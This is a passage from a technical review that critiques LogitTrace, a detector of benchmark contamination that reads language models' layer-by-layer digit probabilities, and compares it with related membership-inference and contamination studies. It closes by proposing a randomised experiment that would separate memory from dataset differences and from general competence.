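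Minerva Math is the most doubtful case. Yan and colleagues treat it as contaminated for Qwen2.5-Math-7B because training the model with rewards unrelated to correctness sharply raised its accuracy on the benchmark, while the answers became more predictable to the model. Wu and colleagues found that the model completed almost none of the benchmark verbatim. Both findings could be correct if the model had seen the answers or solutions in other wording. Minerva Math's 272 problems make up about two thirds of the clean pool, going by the sizes Wu and colleagues list. LogitTrace can't settle whether these problems are contaminated, because it was trained on the disputed labels.

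### Detection rates on original and reworded problems

He and colleagues tested LogitTrace on the original problems and on three altered sets written by GPT-4o-mini. The rephrased set has new wording, and the translated set is in French with numbers and formulas unchanged. The instructions for the third set, which they call "perturbed", are nearly the same as those for rephrasing. They tell GPT-4o-mini to change the word order and replace words with synonyms while keeping the numbers and the meaning. The correct answer stays the same, so this set doesn't test whether the model can adapt when the problem itself changes, as some perturbation tests do.

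Each cell gives the detection rate and then the false positive rate.

| Text | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6% / 5.6% | 89.4% / 5.6% | 95.7% / 12.8% | 87.5% / 14.8% |
| Rephrased | 63.1% / 2.2% | 56.2% / 2.6% | 63.0% / 4.1% | 93.1% / 13.1% |
| Translated | 20.0% / 1.5% | 64.2% / 9.4% | 46.4% / 4.5% | 78.1% / 10.1% |
| Perturbed | 60.1% / 1.5% | 51.7% / 1.9% | 61.0% / 4.5% | 64.4% / 13.9% |

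On the original text, the detector separates the two groups well, flagging 87.5 to 95.7% of the contaminated items and about 6 to 14% of the clean ones. The clean pool for the Qwen models holds about 400 problems. If the rates come from the 20% that He and colleagues set aside, they are based on roughly 80 clean items, and one more false positive would raise the false-positive rate by more than a percentage point.

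The detector loses about a third of its detections on three of the models when items are reworded, and nearly four fifths on Qwen2.5-7B when they are translated. These losses are too large to call it robust to such changes, as He et al. do, though it does hold up better than a test that needs the exact wording. The false positive rate also fell in most cases (for Qwen2.5-7B, from 5.6% to 2.2% on rephrased text), which suggests that rewording lowers the scores of both groups. Part of the loss may therefore come from the cutoff, and a lower one might recover some of the missed items.

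Some of the misses may not be errors. An item keeps its contaminated label after translation because the English original was in the model's training data. If the model can't recall the answer from the French version, it has to work it out or guess. Leaving the item unflagged would then be a mistake only if the detector is meant to find contamination rather than recall. The labels record only exposure, so the results can't show which of the missed items the model answered from recall.

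The figures for Qwen3-8B need more caution. Its detection rate is higher on rephrased problems than on the originals, which is hard to explain if the detector responds to a memory of the original text. The 64.4% for perturbed text is also doubtful, because another table in the later version of the paper gives the detector's recall, which is the same measure, as 0.900 in the same condition. A rival method also has exactly 64.4% for this model on perturbed text, so the figure may be a copying error.

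### How much of the signal comes from the early layers?

He and colleagues trained a network for LogitTrace instead of setting a rule such as "flag any item that commits before layer 10", because they concluded that the signal lies in the whole pattern of how the digits' probabilities rise and compete. LogitTrace began with the idea of early commitment, and the abstract of the first version still describes contaminated items as locking onto an answer in the early layers. In the methods section of the same version, however, they call the idea that contaminated samples simply lock onto the correct digit early "an oversimplification", because several digits often stay active through many layers, even for clean items.

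Their test with restricted depth supports the broader view. They trained further detectors on only the first third or the first half of the layers and reported the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged items that really are contaminated:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

| Layers used | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
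| First third | 68.7% | 64.5% |
| First half | 81.4% | 75.8% |
| All | 95.2% | 88.9% |

He and colleagues take the top row as evidence that early layers already hold strong cues. However, a detector can get a high F1 score just by flagging every item. Its detection rate would be 100% and its precision would equal the share of contaminated items, s, so its F1 would be 2s/(1 + s). For Qwen2.5-7B, the full-depth figures (95.6% detected, 5.6% false positives, F1 of 95.2%) imply that s is about 52%, assuming that all three come from the same items. Flagging everything would then score 68%, almost the same as the detector that uses the first third of the layers. If two thirds of the items were contaminated, flagging everything would score 80%. So the F1 score alone doesn't show that the first third of Qwen's layers carries any signal. For Llama, the same calculation gives an s of about 40% and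 a baseline of 57%, and 64.5% is a modest improvement on that.

The gains come from deeper layers. This fits the finding by Yan's team that Qwen2.5-Math-7B triggers the retrieval of memorised answers in layers 18 to 20 of 28, and the fact that the logit lens is generally unreliable in the first third of a network.

The paper's figures seem to suggest the opposite. In averaged trajectories, one digit dominates within the first ten layers for contaminated items, while predictions for clean items stay uncertain for longer. He and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, a technique that marks the parts of an input to which a classifier's score is most sensitive, and found sharp peaks in the shallow layers for contaminated items. But the classifier works on normalised values, and the values at early layers already depend on later ones, as items A and B show at layer 1. A peak at layer 3 means that the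 normalised value there matters to the classifier, but the information behind that value may have come from layer 20. The averaged trajectories include only items that the detector classified correctly, and further plots show the ten that it classified most confidently. These plots help show what the detector responds to, but they are little evidence of how typical the pattern is.

He and colleagues add that the digit that dominates early is sometimes not the digit of the correct answer. This is odd if the model is recalling a leaked answer, which should begin with the right digit. The model might have stored something else about the problem, such as a number from the solution. A simpler explanation is that a digit can stand out in the normalised digit channels without being the most probable.

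The later version also compares network designs, partly to show that the order of events across the layers matters. One of the simpler designs averages each channel over depth and classifies the item from the 24 averages. It reached an AUROC of 0.504, which is guessing, and the obvious reading is that the averages contain nothing useful and the trajectory contains everything. The stated procedure makes this result unavoidable. Normalising a channel over the layers sets its mean over the layers to zero:

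Σ z_l = Σ (x_l − μ) / σ = 0

So if He and colleagues normalised as they describe, the simple design received 24 zeros for every item, contaminated or clean, and no classifier can separate identical inputs. The small departure from 0.5 could come from rounding. We therefore can't learn anything about trajectories from this failure. The convolutional network also averages over depth, but it first applies filters to the values and sets negative outputs to zero. The resulting averages differ from item to item, which avoids the problem.

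A fairer comparison would average the channels before normalising them, or use only the final layer's probabilities. If a classifier given only the maximum and entropy of those final probabilities came close to 95% F1, the earlier layers would add little.

### Planting memories by fine-tuning

The strongest evidence that LogitTrace responds to memory comes from an experiment in which He and colleagues created the contamination themselves. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on problems it had supposedly never seen, and ran the existing detector on those problems before and after, with the same cutoff. Any change in the verdicts must therefore come from the fine-tuning.

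They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices alongside them. The rank of these matrices, r, sets how much the model can learn. The number of trainable parameters rises from 20 million at r = 8 to 1.3 billion at r = 512. They trained the model on the problems 32 times at every rank. Exact reconstruction is the share of items whose expected text the model reproduced exactly.

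| Rank | Exact reconstruction | Flagged as contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 14.9% |
| 16 | 41.8% | 19.0% |
| 32 | 52.2% | 29.7% |
| 64 | 58.9% | 38.0% |
| 128 | 69.8% | 39.9% |
| 256 | 75.9% | 44.3% |
| 512 | 78.5% | 45.1% |

Both measures rise at every step. The caption in the first version mentions a drop in flagged items at very large ranks, but the figures show no such drop. For one item that He and colleagues followed, the detector's probability of contamination went from 0.20 without fine-tuning to 0.62 at rank 16, 0.92 at rank 64 and 0.98 at rank 256. The text of the problem stayed the same, so LogitTrace cannot be responding only to the text. Something about the trained model changed the trajectories, and the change grew as the model memorised more.

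The detector may have responded to something other than memory of these particular problems, because thirty-two passes over a small set of mathematics problems can alter a model in other ways. The model may become more confident about numbers in general, adapt to the format, or lose some of its earlier abilities, and any of these could move its trajectories towards what the detector classifies as contaminated. He and colleagues report no control for this. One would be to fine-tune a second copy of the model for equally long on different problems of the same kind, then run the detector on the original items. If the share of flagged items stayed near 2%, memory of the specific problems would be the best explanation. If it rose to 30 or 40%, the detector would be responding to fine-tuning in general.

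The detector also missed 54.9% of the trained items at the highest rank, after 32 exposures to each. The model could reproduce 78.5% of the items exactly, so the detector missed more than two in five of those, even if every item it flagged was among them. It detected 95.7% of the supposedly natural contamination in the same model. Memories from LoRA training may form differently from memories from pre-training, which would make the experiment a poor model of the real case. The natural comparison may also have been easier because its contaminated and clean items come from different exams, so a classifier could use differences between the exams as well as signs of memorisation.

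Two details of the set-up make the numbers harder to interpret. The detector flagged 2.2% of the items before fine-tuning, well below its 12.8% false positive rate on clean items for Llama in the main results. The experiment may have used a favourable selection of items, or items that the detector had already learned to classify as clean. He and colleagues also describe the training text as problems joined together and cut into 1,024-token blocks, and they don't mention answers. If the model trained on the questions alone, it had no answers to recall, and the rise in flagged items would have to come from familiarity with the questions.

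### Other detectors that read a model's internal states

An older detector, *DICE* (2024), comes closer to supplying the missing control. It detects contamination from fine-tuning on mathematics problems. *DICE* compares a contaminated fine-tuned model with an uncontaminated one, picks the layer that best shows the difference, and trains a small neural network on the internal states at that layer. Because both models are fine-tuned, the comparison removes much of the general effect of fine-tuning. After training on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the detector also worked on paraphrased versions and on GSM-hard, a variant with larger numbers. But *DICE* uses the full internal state at a single layer, so its success doesn't show that the prediction's path across layers can reveal contamination.

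A method closer to LogitTrace appeared a month after LogitTrace's first version. *RADAR* (Kattamuri, Fartale and colleagues, 2025) computes 37 features from a model's confidence, attention and internal states. Several are based directly on the early-commitment idea, such as the mean confidence in the first half of the layers, the layer at which confidence peaks, and the number of times it changes direction. Four standard classifiers vote on whether the model is recalling or reasoning. Together they classified 93 of 100 test prompts correctly, and all seven errors were among the 30 prompts that the team considered ambiguous.

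This result has almost no bearing on contamination. The model was DialoGPT-medium, a small chatbot far weaker than the models in the LogitTrace study, and the classifiers were trained on only 30 prompts. Kattamuri and colleagues labelled the prompts by question type, not by what the model had seen. "The capital of France is" counts as recall and "If X is the capital of France, then X is" counts as reasoning, although both require the same stored fact. "2 + 2 equals" is labelled recall in the training set, but "What is the sum of 10 and 15?" is labelled reasoning in the test set. The classifiers may have learned to tell short factual prompts from longer ones containing "if". A classifier's verdict can also count as correct when DialoGPT gets the answer wrong, and so has neither recalled nor derived the right one.

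Yan and colleagues provide the most informative newer evidence. They compared leaked questions with questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the four models in the LogitTrace study, had answered correctly all along. Both groups come from the same benchmarks, so a difference in source can't explain what separates them. A difference in difficulty still could, because the original model failed on the leaked questions and got the others right.

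In layer-by-layer plots of the internal states, the two groups largely overlapped in the early layers and separated in the middle ones. A linear classifier distinguished them best at layer 20 of 28. He and colleagues saw contaminated items diverge much earlier, in the first ten layers, but the comparison is loose because they used digit probabilities without reward training, whereas this analysis used full internal states after it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed almost no probability for the answer until the last few layers, whether the answer was right or wrong. LogitTrace can still find early differences in such a model because it rescales the digit probabilities to add up to one, even when they make up almost none of the total.

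Yan and colleagues then built a detector from a linear classifier at layer 19, setting the cutoff so that 99% of their control prompts scored below it. It flagged 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 problems (62%). Among newer problems, it flagged none of 30 from AIME 2025, none of 100 from LiveMathBench, none of 100 from a set of olympiad problems and 3 of 100 from another recent set. The detection rate is far below LogitTrace's 89.4% for the same model on original text, but the false positive rate, 3 in 330, is also far below LogitTrace's 5.6%. A stricter cutoff would lower both rates in this way, so the figures don't show which detector is better.

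They also tested whether the answers to flagged problems depended on retrieval. Whenever the detector flagged a problem, they halved the activity of 50 neurons in layer 19 that they had linked to retrieval. Accuracy on the 128 problems fell from 100% to 85%, a loss of 19 answers. For the answers that changed, this test provides more than correlational evidence, and LogitTrace has no equivalent. But the model still answered about three quarters of the flagged problems correctly. It may have retrieved those answers in another way or worked them out.

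All of these results involve heavy exposure or models that researchers strongly suspect of it. Braun looked for a trace of weaker exposure in the residual stream, using versions of a model that other researchers had deliberately contaminated with known numbers of copies of test items. Braun found no reliable sign of contamination at either of the two copy counts examined, possibly because a test item leaves no readable trace until the model has been trained on it often enough. The LoRA experiment trained Llama on each planted problem 32 times, so the rise from 2.2% to 45.1% doesn't show how LogitTrace would handle a question that appeared once or twice in pre-training.

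## Is the detector finding memory or telling two datasets apart?

He et al. took LogitTrace's contaminated items from some sources and its clean items from others. A classifier trained on these items can use any feature that separates the two labels. If the sources differ in date, subject, difficulty or answer format, it can learn those differences and score well without detecting memorisation.

LogitTrace's sources differ in several of these ways. The AIME is a school competition whose answers are always whole numbers from 0 to 999. Minerva Math, the largest clean source for the Qwen models, has questions from university science courses, and their answers can be decimals or formulas. The digit channels are sensitive to this difference because LogitTrace rescales the digit probabilities however small they are. When a model is about to write a formula, the channels still record the relative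 probabilities of digits it was not going to output. The resulting trajectory may well look unsettled, which is how a clean item's trajectory is supposed to look.

Answer format alone could partly separate the two datasets. As an invented example, suppose the answer starts with a digit in 90% of contaminated items and 40% of clean ones. A rule that flags every item whose answer starts with a digit would then have a detection rate of 90%, a false positive rate of 40% and an AUROC of 0.75. The real difference may be smaller, since Math500 also contains answers that are not plain numbers.

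All this is inference, since nobody has published a test of it on LogitTrace. The four methods that He and colleagues compare it with all query the model, so the comparison doesn't show how well a classifier could do from the text alone. Testing on the held-out 20% of items doesn't separate the two explanations either, because those items come from the same sources as the other 80%. The results on altered problems fit both explanations. Translation into French cut LogitTrace's detection rate on Qwen2.5-7B to 20%, but its AUROC only fell from 0.982 to 0.837, and for the other three models the AUROC on translated problems was between 0.865 and 0.927. So the detector still ranked most contaminated items above most clean ones. This may be because the model's memory of the items survives translation, or because translation leaves the subject, difficulty, formulas and answer unchanged, so a classifier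 that had learned to tell the exams apart would still work.

The LoRA experiment avoids this confound because the text stayed the same, but it doesn't show how much of the separation in the main results comes from memory. An easy check would be to compute trajectories for the same items with a model whose training data are public and contain none of them. If a classifier trained on those trajectories separated the two groups almost as well, memory could not be the reason for that model's separation.

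### Classifiers that never query the model

Researchers studying membership inference, a related problem, have already run into this confound. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. To test one, researchers need texts that were in the data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). For many models, they can be sure a text was absent only if it appeared after training, so they often split the two groups by date.

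Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight published test sets for such attacks. For each, they built a "blind" classifier that used only the text or image captions and never queried the model. These classifiers beat the best reported attack on all eight sets.

| Test set | Measure | Best attack on the model | Blind classifier |
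|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | detection rate at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg | detection rate at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Physics and computing papers, one month apart | detection rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 and its non-members from pages on events after the start of 2023. Checking only the latest date mentioned in each text detected 52.3% of members. The 94.7% came from a classifier based only on which words occur in a text, trained on 80% of the items and tested on the rest.

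Attempts to remove the differences did not fully succeed. Books in the Gutenberg set were matched by year of publication, but members and non-members had been added to the online library at different times. Between those times, the library changed the format of its preface, including a file ending from .htm to .html. Even with all formatting removed, the text of the books still gave a detection rate of 16.6% at 1% false positives. Another set, of image captions, used items chosen to be hard to tell apart on average, but Das and colleagues found that unusual items still distinguished the groups, for instance through stray Russian letters.

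An attack that scores lower than a blind classifier may still detect some memory, but its score can't show this, because the text alone is enough to explain a higher one. A trajectory detector uses only digit probabilities, so it depends on the text less directly than a word count does. But the model computes those probabilities from the text, so a difference in subject or difficulty between the two datasets can still affect them.

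### Item sets that differ only in exposure

The remedy is to compare exchangeable sets, which nobody could tell apart by their text alone if neither had been in training. Braun describes three ways to build them.

With random injection, researchers randomly split one pool of items before training, add one half to the training data and withhold the other. Any other difference between the halves is due to chance, which a statistical test can account for. This is the only exact method, but it requires control over training.

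A commissioned twin is a new set of questions written to match an existing benchmark. GSM1k, for example, matches the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K on human solve rate, number of solution steps and answer size. A twin and its original are exchangeable only to the extent that the writers matched everything that matters.

The last option is to use a body of text whose creators set part of it aside. One example is the Pile, a public corpus. The Pythia models trained on one part of it, and its creators kept another part from the same sources for validation. Braun warns that some sections of the Pile change over time, so each section needs its own check.

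LogitTrace's sets meet none of these conditions, because they differ in source and partly in date. The same would be true of most attempts to audit a published benchmark, since few benchmarks have a closely matched second set. Braun recommends that creators set aside a random share of the items when they first release a benchmark, which takes little effort and would allow an exact comparison later.

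A text-only classifier is a useful check on any pair of sets, because if it can separate them, they aren't exchangeable. Failing to separate them doesn't prove that they are, since a better classifier might still succeed, as with the image captions that looked alike on average.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, tested an internal-state detector on both kinds of set. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on half of a small collection of new texts, then trained a linear classifier, or probe, to identify from the copy's internal states which texts the copy had been trained on. They then applied the probe to the original model. It reached an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA with a Pythia model, and 0.603 on their own set of research abstracts, also split by date, with a 13-billion-parameter model.

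Liu and colleagues also tested the detector on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that other researchers had deliberately contaminated with benchmark questions. Here the members and non-members came from the same benchmarks, with no split by date. The AUROC was 0.540 for medical questions added to the training data once and 0.519 for common-sense questions added twice. With about 800 test items in each group, chance would move an AUROC of 0.5 by about 0.014 either way, so the first result is probably better than guessing and the second may not be. Liu and colleagues call detection at such low exposure unsatisfactory. One or two copies may leave too little memory to detect, so we can't attribute the drop from 0.698 to the better-matched sets alone. But the higher scores come only from sets where differences between the member and non-member text could explain them.

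### Familiarity and competence

Exchangeable sets remove differences in the text, but a detector may still respond to whether the model can answer the question. This is a problem because contamination raises accuracy. Braun explains how this happens with detectors that use the model's internal state after the correct answer has been added to the prompt. That state reflects how well the answer matches the model's prediction, so it indicates whether the model would have answered correctly.

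Comparing suspected items with clean ones can mislead in two ways. If the suspected items are slightly easier, the detector can separate the two sets even when the model isn't contaminated. If the items are equally difficult and the model is contaminated, the detector separates them because the model answers more of the contaminated items correctly. The flag is then correct, but it only repeats the difference in accuracy and can't explain it.

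Braun therefore requires detectors to use only the state before the answer. LogitTrace meets this requirement because it uses the last position of the prompt, but this gives it limited protection. The model predicts the first token of its answer at that position, and the digit channels track that prediction as it forms. The detector isn't given the correct answer, but it can pick up how readily the model settles on an answer, and models tend to do so more readily when they can answer the question. Any probe that uses the late layers at the end of the prompt has the same weakness, to a lesser degree.

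LogitTrace applies the detector trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the mathematics questions in MMLU, where nobody knows which items the model had seen. The detector flagged 94.9% of them, and the model's accuracy was 33 percentage points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest. LogitTrace takes this as a sign that the detector carries over to a new benchmark. But a detector that only picked out questions the model can solve would produce the same gap, and it would also flag nearly everything if most of these questions are easy for a model specialised in mathematics.

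One way to separate familiarity from competence is to keep only questions that a comparable model gets right without having seen them. The tested model would presumably have got these right without seeing them too, so a detector should still distinguish seen items from unseen ones if it tracks familiarity, but not if it tracks competence.

### Braun's test for a memory signal

Braun tried to build a test that responds only to what the text can't explain. It uses a linear probe at each layer, which multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a fitted weight and adds up the results. A high total marks the item as suspect. Braun fits the weights on some items and measures accuracy on others, averaged over the two groups so that guessing scores 0.5. The control is a text-only classifier. Its inputs are short character sequences, simple counts such as length and the share of digits,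 the average of the model's input vectors for the tokens, and how predictable the text is to a separate model.

The obvious measure is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of the control:

excess at layer l = A_l − A_text

On simulated data with no contamination, this measure produced more false alarms when the control used more features. A test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so 3% of the time with 96 control features and 99% of the time with 1,200. With a fixed number of items, a classifier with more features estimates its weights less accurately. The control's accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570 as features were added, and the "excess" grew by the same amount. An analyst who added controls to be thorough would therefore have been more likely to report contamination that wasn't there.

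Braun's solution is to test how the probe's accuracy changes with depth:

T = Σ w_l A_l, where Σ w_l = 0

The weights w_l rise from negative in the early layers to positive in the late ones. This weighting assumes that differences in the text are already present at the input, whereas a memory has to be retrieved in later layers. With three layers and weights of −1, 0 and 1, accuracies of 0.60, 0.64 and 0.66 give T = 0.06. Subtracting the control's accuracy from every layer leaves T at 0.06, so the control can no longer distort the result.

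But the probe's accuracy can also change with depth when the two sets differ only in their text. In one simulation where it rose with depth, the test gave false alarms 72% of the time. In another, where it fell, the test lost nearly all its ability to detect contamination. Braun therefore measures the pattern with a placebo comparison. The program splits the clean reference set into two groups that differ in some feature of their text, such that the groups are about as easy to tell apart at the input as the real sets are. Neither group was in training, so the way the probe's accuracy changes with depth here must come from the text. Subtracting this baseline gives

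T_adj = Σ w_l (A_l − A_l,placebo)

The p-value comes from a permutation test. The program shuffles the labels "suspect" and "clean" many times, refits the probes each time and counts how often the shuffled labels give a T at least as large as the real labels do. Refitting matters because a test that kept the original probes would ignore the uncertainty in their weights. In the simulations, that test had a false alarm rate of up to 9% in conditions where the permutation test's rate stayed near 2%.

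### What the audits found

Braun first ran the protocol on two Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million parameters. On GitHub and Wikipedia texts from the Pile, the text-only classifier was right 49 to 52% of the time, so the sets passed the exchangeability check. The baseline varied by only 3 to 4 percentage points across layers, and none of the four audits found signs of memory, with p-values from 0.94 to 1.00.

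On WikiMIA, the text-only classifier was right about 86% of the time, and the baseline varied across layers by 12.6 points in one model and 29.1 in the other, peaking in the middle layers. The baseline compares two groups of texts that neither model had trained on, so a rise and fall across the layers is not in itself a sign of memory. T was positive for both models on WikiMIA, but the protocol allows no verdict because the dataset fails the exchangeability check.

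The stricter test used the same family of deliberately contaminated models as Liu and colleagues, but with many more copies of the benchmark items in the training data. The researchers who built the models had added a random part of PIQA, a test of physical common sense, either 7 or 50 times. Braun compared the added items with the withheld ones, once using each item's full text and once using only the question.

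| Copies | Text used | p-value, baseline treated as exact | p-value, baseline uncertainty included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | full | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | full | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |

At first, one of the four comparisons appeared to detect contamination, with a p-value of 0.0075. It was a strange place for a detection, because the same items gave nothing clear at 50 copies. The cause turned out to be the placebo baseline. It depends on how the program happens to split the reference set, and the permutation test had treated it as exact. When Braun repeated the split with eight random seeds, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.31 times that of the permutation results. Combining two independent sources of error gives

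√(1 + 1.31²) ≈ 1.65

so the true uncertainty was about 1.65 times larger than the test had assumed. A p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a result about 2.43 standard deviations above zero. Dividing by 1.65 leaves 1.48, or a p-value of roughly 0.07, close to the 0.0745 that Braun obtained by simulation. With that correction, no audit showed contamination.

### How much this counts against trajectory detectors

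These results give more reason to doubt the method of proof than to doubt LogitTrace itself. Braun's linear probes test for a direction in the internal state that marks familiar text, whereas LogitTrace applies a non-linear network to how the digit probabilities change across layers. A recalled answer could form in an unusual way without leaving a general mark of familiarity that a linear probe could detect.

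Braun's models are also small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, against 7 or 8 billion in the LogitTrace experiments. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on the same data and found that the larger ones memorised text after fewer copies. Low exposure is a good explanation for the null results on the Pile, which the Pythia models were trained on for about one pass, and for the weak results of Liu and colleagues at one and two copies. It is less convincing for results at 50 copies. Well-known competition problems may appear online far more often than that, but Wei and colleagues also found that memorisation depends on the number of copies relative to the size of the training set, and current training sets are much larger than those of the test models.

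A null result is weak evidence that a signal is absent, especially when the test's correction is noisier than the effect it corrects. In simulations run before Braun discovered that noise, the protocol needed a difference of one to two accuracy points between the input and the best layer to detect contamination reliably. A memory signal strong enough to give LogitTrace an AUROC of 0.96 or more would produce a far larger difference if a linear probe could detect it. So either the signal takes a form that linear probes miss, or it needs larger models or heavier exposure, or much of LogitTrace's separation comes from its datasets, and the audits don't show which.

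*Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. Its detector computes about 2,000 features for a 16-layer model, including the confidence and entropy of each layer's predictions, the size of the change from one layer to the next, and attention patterns. Some of these features rest on the same idea as LogitTrace, that a model takes a shortcut on memorised content and its internal state settles sooner. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then classifies the text as a member or non-member.

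Output tests performed close to chance at telling the Pile's training texts from its held-out texts for Wikipedia, medical papers and a technology forum. The new detector's AUROC was mostly between 0.7 and 0.9. It reached 0.87 on Wikipedia texts with the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, where Braun found nothing using the same model and source. The detector worked best with features from the middle layers and less well with those from the final layer, which would explain why output tests miss the signal.

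This result would support trajectory detectors if it holds, but Makhija and colleagues report no text-only baseline, and the way their texts were selected may have introduced a difference between members and non-members. The benchmark they used filters the non-members by how many 13-word sequences they share with the training data, and the main version allows up to 80% overlap. With a stricter version that has less than 20% overlap, the AUROC on computer code rose from 0.73 to 0.84 for a 1-billion-parameter model. Less overlap makes the non-members less familiar, as they point out, but it also selects for unusual text, which a blind classifier might recognise. They also tested on WikiMIA and BookMIA, where blind classifiers already do well.

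Another of their experiments gives more support to the memory explanation. The benchmark that supplies the Pile texts also includes altered copies, in which BERT replaced about 15% of the words. With the 1-billion-parameter model, the same detector classified only 14.6% of the altered copies of Wikipedia member texts as members. A classifier that relied on topic should have classified many more of them as members. However, the replacement words also make a text less predictable, which could by itself lower the confidence features. *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) found that even strong attacks stay below an AUROC of 0.7 in practical settings. A score near 0.9 on exchangeable sets would therefore be a large advance, and running a blind classifier on exactly the same texts would be a quick way to check it.

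### Same items, different models

*DICE* compares two models on the same questions, so differences in the text cannot explain how its detector tells them apart. The uncontaminated model was trained on general instructions, and the contaminated one was also trained on half of the GSM8K test set. The detector reached an AUROC of 1.000 on that half.

The detector also reached 0.999 on the other half, which neither model had trained on, so it can't depend on memory of particular items. It detects that a model has trained on this kind of problem. *DICE* set out to detect this because it counts training on similar problems as a form of contamination, but detecting such training is different from detecting recall. When the leaked half made up a tenth of the fine-tuning data, the contaminated model answered 94.1% of that half correctly and only 15.7% of the other. The comparison therefore doesn't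 control for the effects of practice on arithmetic problems.

LogitTrace's LoRA experiment has the same weakness, because it compares a model before and after training on mathematics. Each design controls for one confound and leaves another open:

| Test | What the two groups share | What could separate them besides memory of the items |
|---|---|---|
| LogitTrace, main results | the model | source, date, difficulty, answer format |
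| LogitTrace, LoRA experiment | the items | general effects of training on mathematics |
| *DICE* | the items | practice on similar problems |
| Makhija and colleagues, Pile texts | the model and the source | effects of filtering the non-members |
| Liu and colleagues, date-split texts | the model | date and topic |
| Braun, PIQA | the model and the benchmark, split at random | chance, and competence in the late layers |

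A developer who wanted to hide contamination could also defeat all of these tests by training or editing a model to remove the signal while keeping most of the benefit.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

The two designs can be combined. Researchers would take new numerical problems that a model can solve some of the time and randomly divide them into halves A and B. They would then train one copy of the model on the problems and answers in half A, and a second copy on those in half B. Both copies would also train on the same ordinary text, with the problems mixed in and repeated the same number of times. Each problem would then appear in only one copy's training data, but both copies would have had the same amount of training on this kind of problem.

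If s₁ and s₂ are the detector's average scores with the first and second model, the effect of having seen an item is

D = ½ [(s₁(A) − s₂(A)) + (s₂(B) − s₁(B))]

Suppose half A scores 0.80 with the first model and 0.55 with the second, and half B scores 0.50 and 0.65. Then D = ½ (0.25 + 0.15) = 0.20. If the first model gave every item 0.10 more for some unrelated reason, the 0.25 would become 0.35, the 0.15 would become 0.05, and D would stay the same. Differences between the texts of A and B also cancel, because D compares each half only with itself.

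The test should use LogitTrace as trained on the original exams, with its cutoff unchanged. If it still ranked seen items above unseen ones with an AUROC of around 0.95, memory would be the best explanation for its published results. If the AUROC fell close to 0.5 even though the models could recall the answers, the published separation would probably be due more to differences between the exams than to memory. A second detector, trained on some of the randomised items and tested on the rest, would show whether trajectories carry a usable signal that LogitTrace had failed to learn.

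To control for competence, researchers should group the problems by whether the original model could solve them before any of this training. Grouping by the trained models' answers would bring the confound back, because exposure affects those answers. Among problems that the original model solved, any difference in trajectories would be a sign of familiarity that accuracy could not reveal. Problems that it failed and a trained model then solved would be the most likely cases of recall, and the unseen half would show how often a model improves without having seen the problem.

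Part of this is possible today without training anything. Wei and colleagues released pairs of models that differ only in whether the training data included inserted texts, among them questions from MMLU and other benchmarks. They randomly assigned each question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and they designed the models to work with the logit lens. Researchers could track the answer letters' probabilities across the layers and see at how many copies, if any, the trajectories begin to differ. In the models trained on less data, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks.

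One of these benchmarks, the pronoun-resolution test WinoGrande, could also separate exposure from recall. Wei and colleagues inserted some of its questions in multiple-choice form. When they tested the same questions as sentences to complete, the models did worse on them than on questions they had never seen. A detector of exposure should flag these questions, but a detector of recall should not, because the memory did not help the models answer. However, the models are too weak to solve competition mathematics, and the inserted benchmarks have few numerical answers, so testing LogitTrace itself would still require the experiment with new problems.

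## Does the signal survive when the model writes out its reasoning?

LogitTrace measures the model's prediction just before the answer, using a prompt that doesn't let the model write out its reasoning first. But current models rarely solve a mathematics problem without first writing a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long. The model makes a separate pass through its layers for each token, so a 5,000-token response has 5,000 prediction trajectories, and a detector has to select the right one.

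When a model writes out its reasoning, the answer usually appears in the text before the final answer position, the obvious place to measure, so the model only has to copy it there. Copying takes few dependent steps, so the prediction may settle in early layers whether the model derived the answer or remembered it. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* includes a layer-by-layer plot of one response by GPT-OSS-120B, a 36-layer open model, to a graduate-level science question. When the model first wrote the answer token "13", the prediction settled only in the deeper layers. On later mentions, "13" appeared in earlier layers. This is only one response, but if the effect is common, a detector trained on answers without written reasoning could flag derived answers as memorised.

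The other option is to take the reading before the model reasons, by closing its reasoning block immediately and asking for the answer. LogitTrace could run on a reasoning model this way. It would then test whether the model has the answer stored or can reach it in one pass, but not whether the model relies on the stored answer when it is free to reason. It could also miss a memorised solution, because a model may be able to recite a posted derivation line by line but not state the result first. Its trajectory before the reasoning would then look like a guess.

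### Commitment across layers and across written steps

A model can commit to an answer across layers, within the single pass that produces one token, or across written steps, when it reaches a sentence after which it would give the same answer however much more it wrote. Either kind of commitment can happen early while the other happens late. A model may revise its answer for fifty sentences and then copy the result in the early layers, or it may hold one answer from the first sentence although that answer becomes readable only in the last few layers each time.

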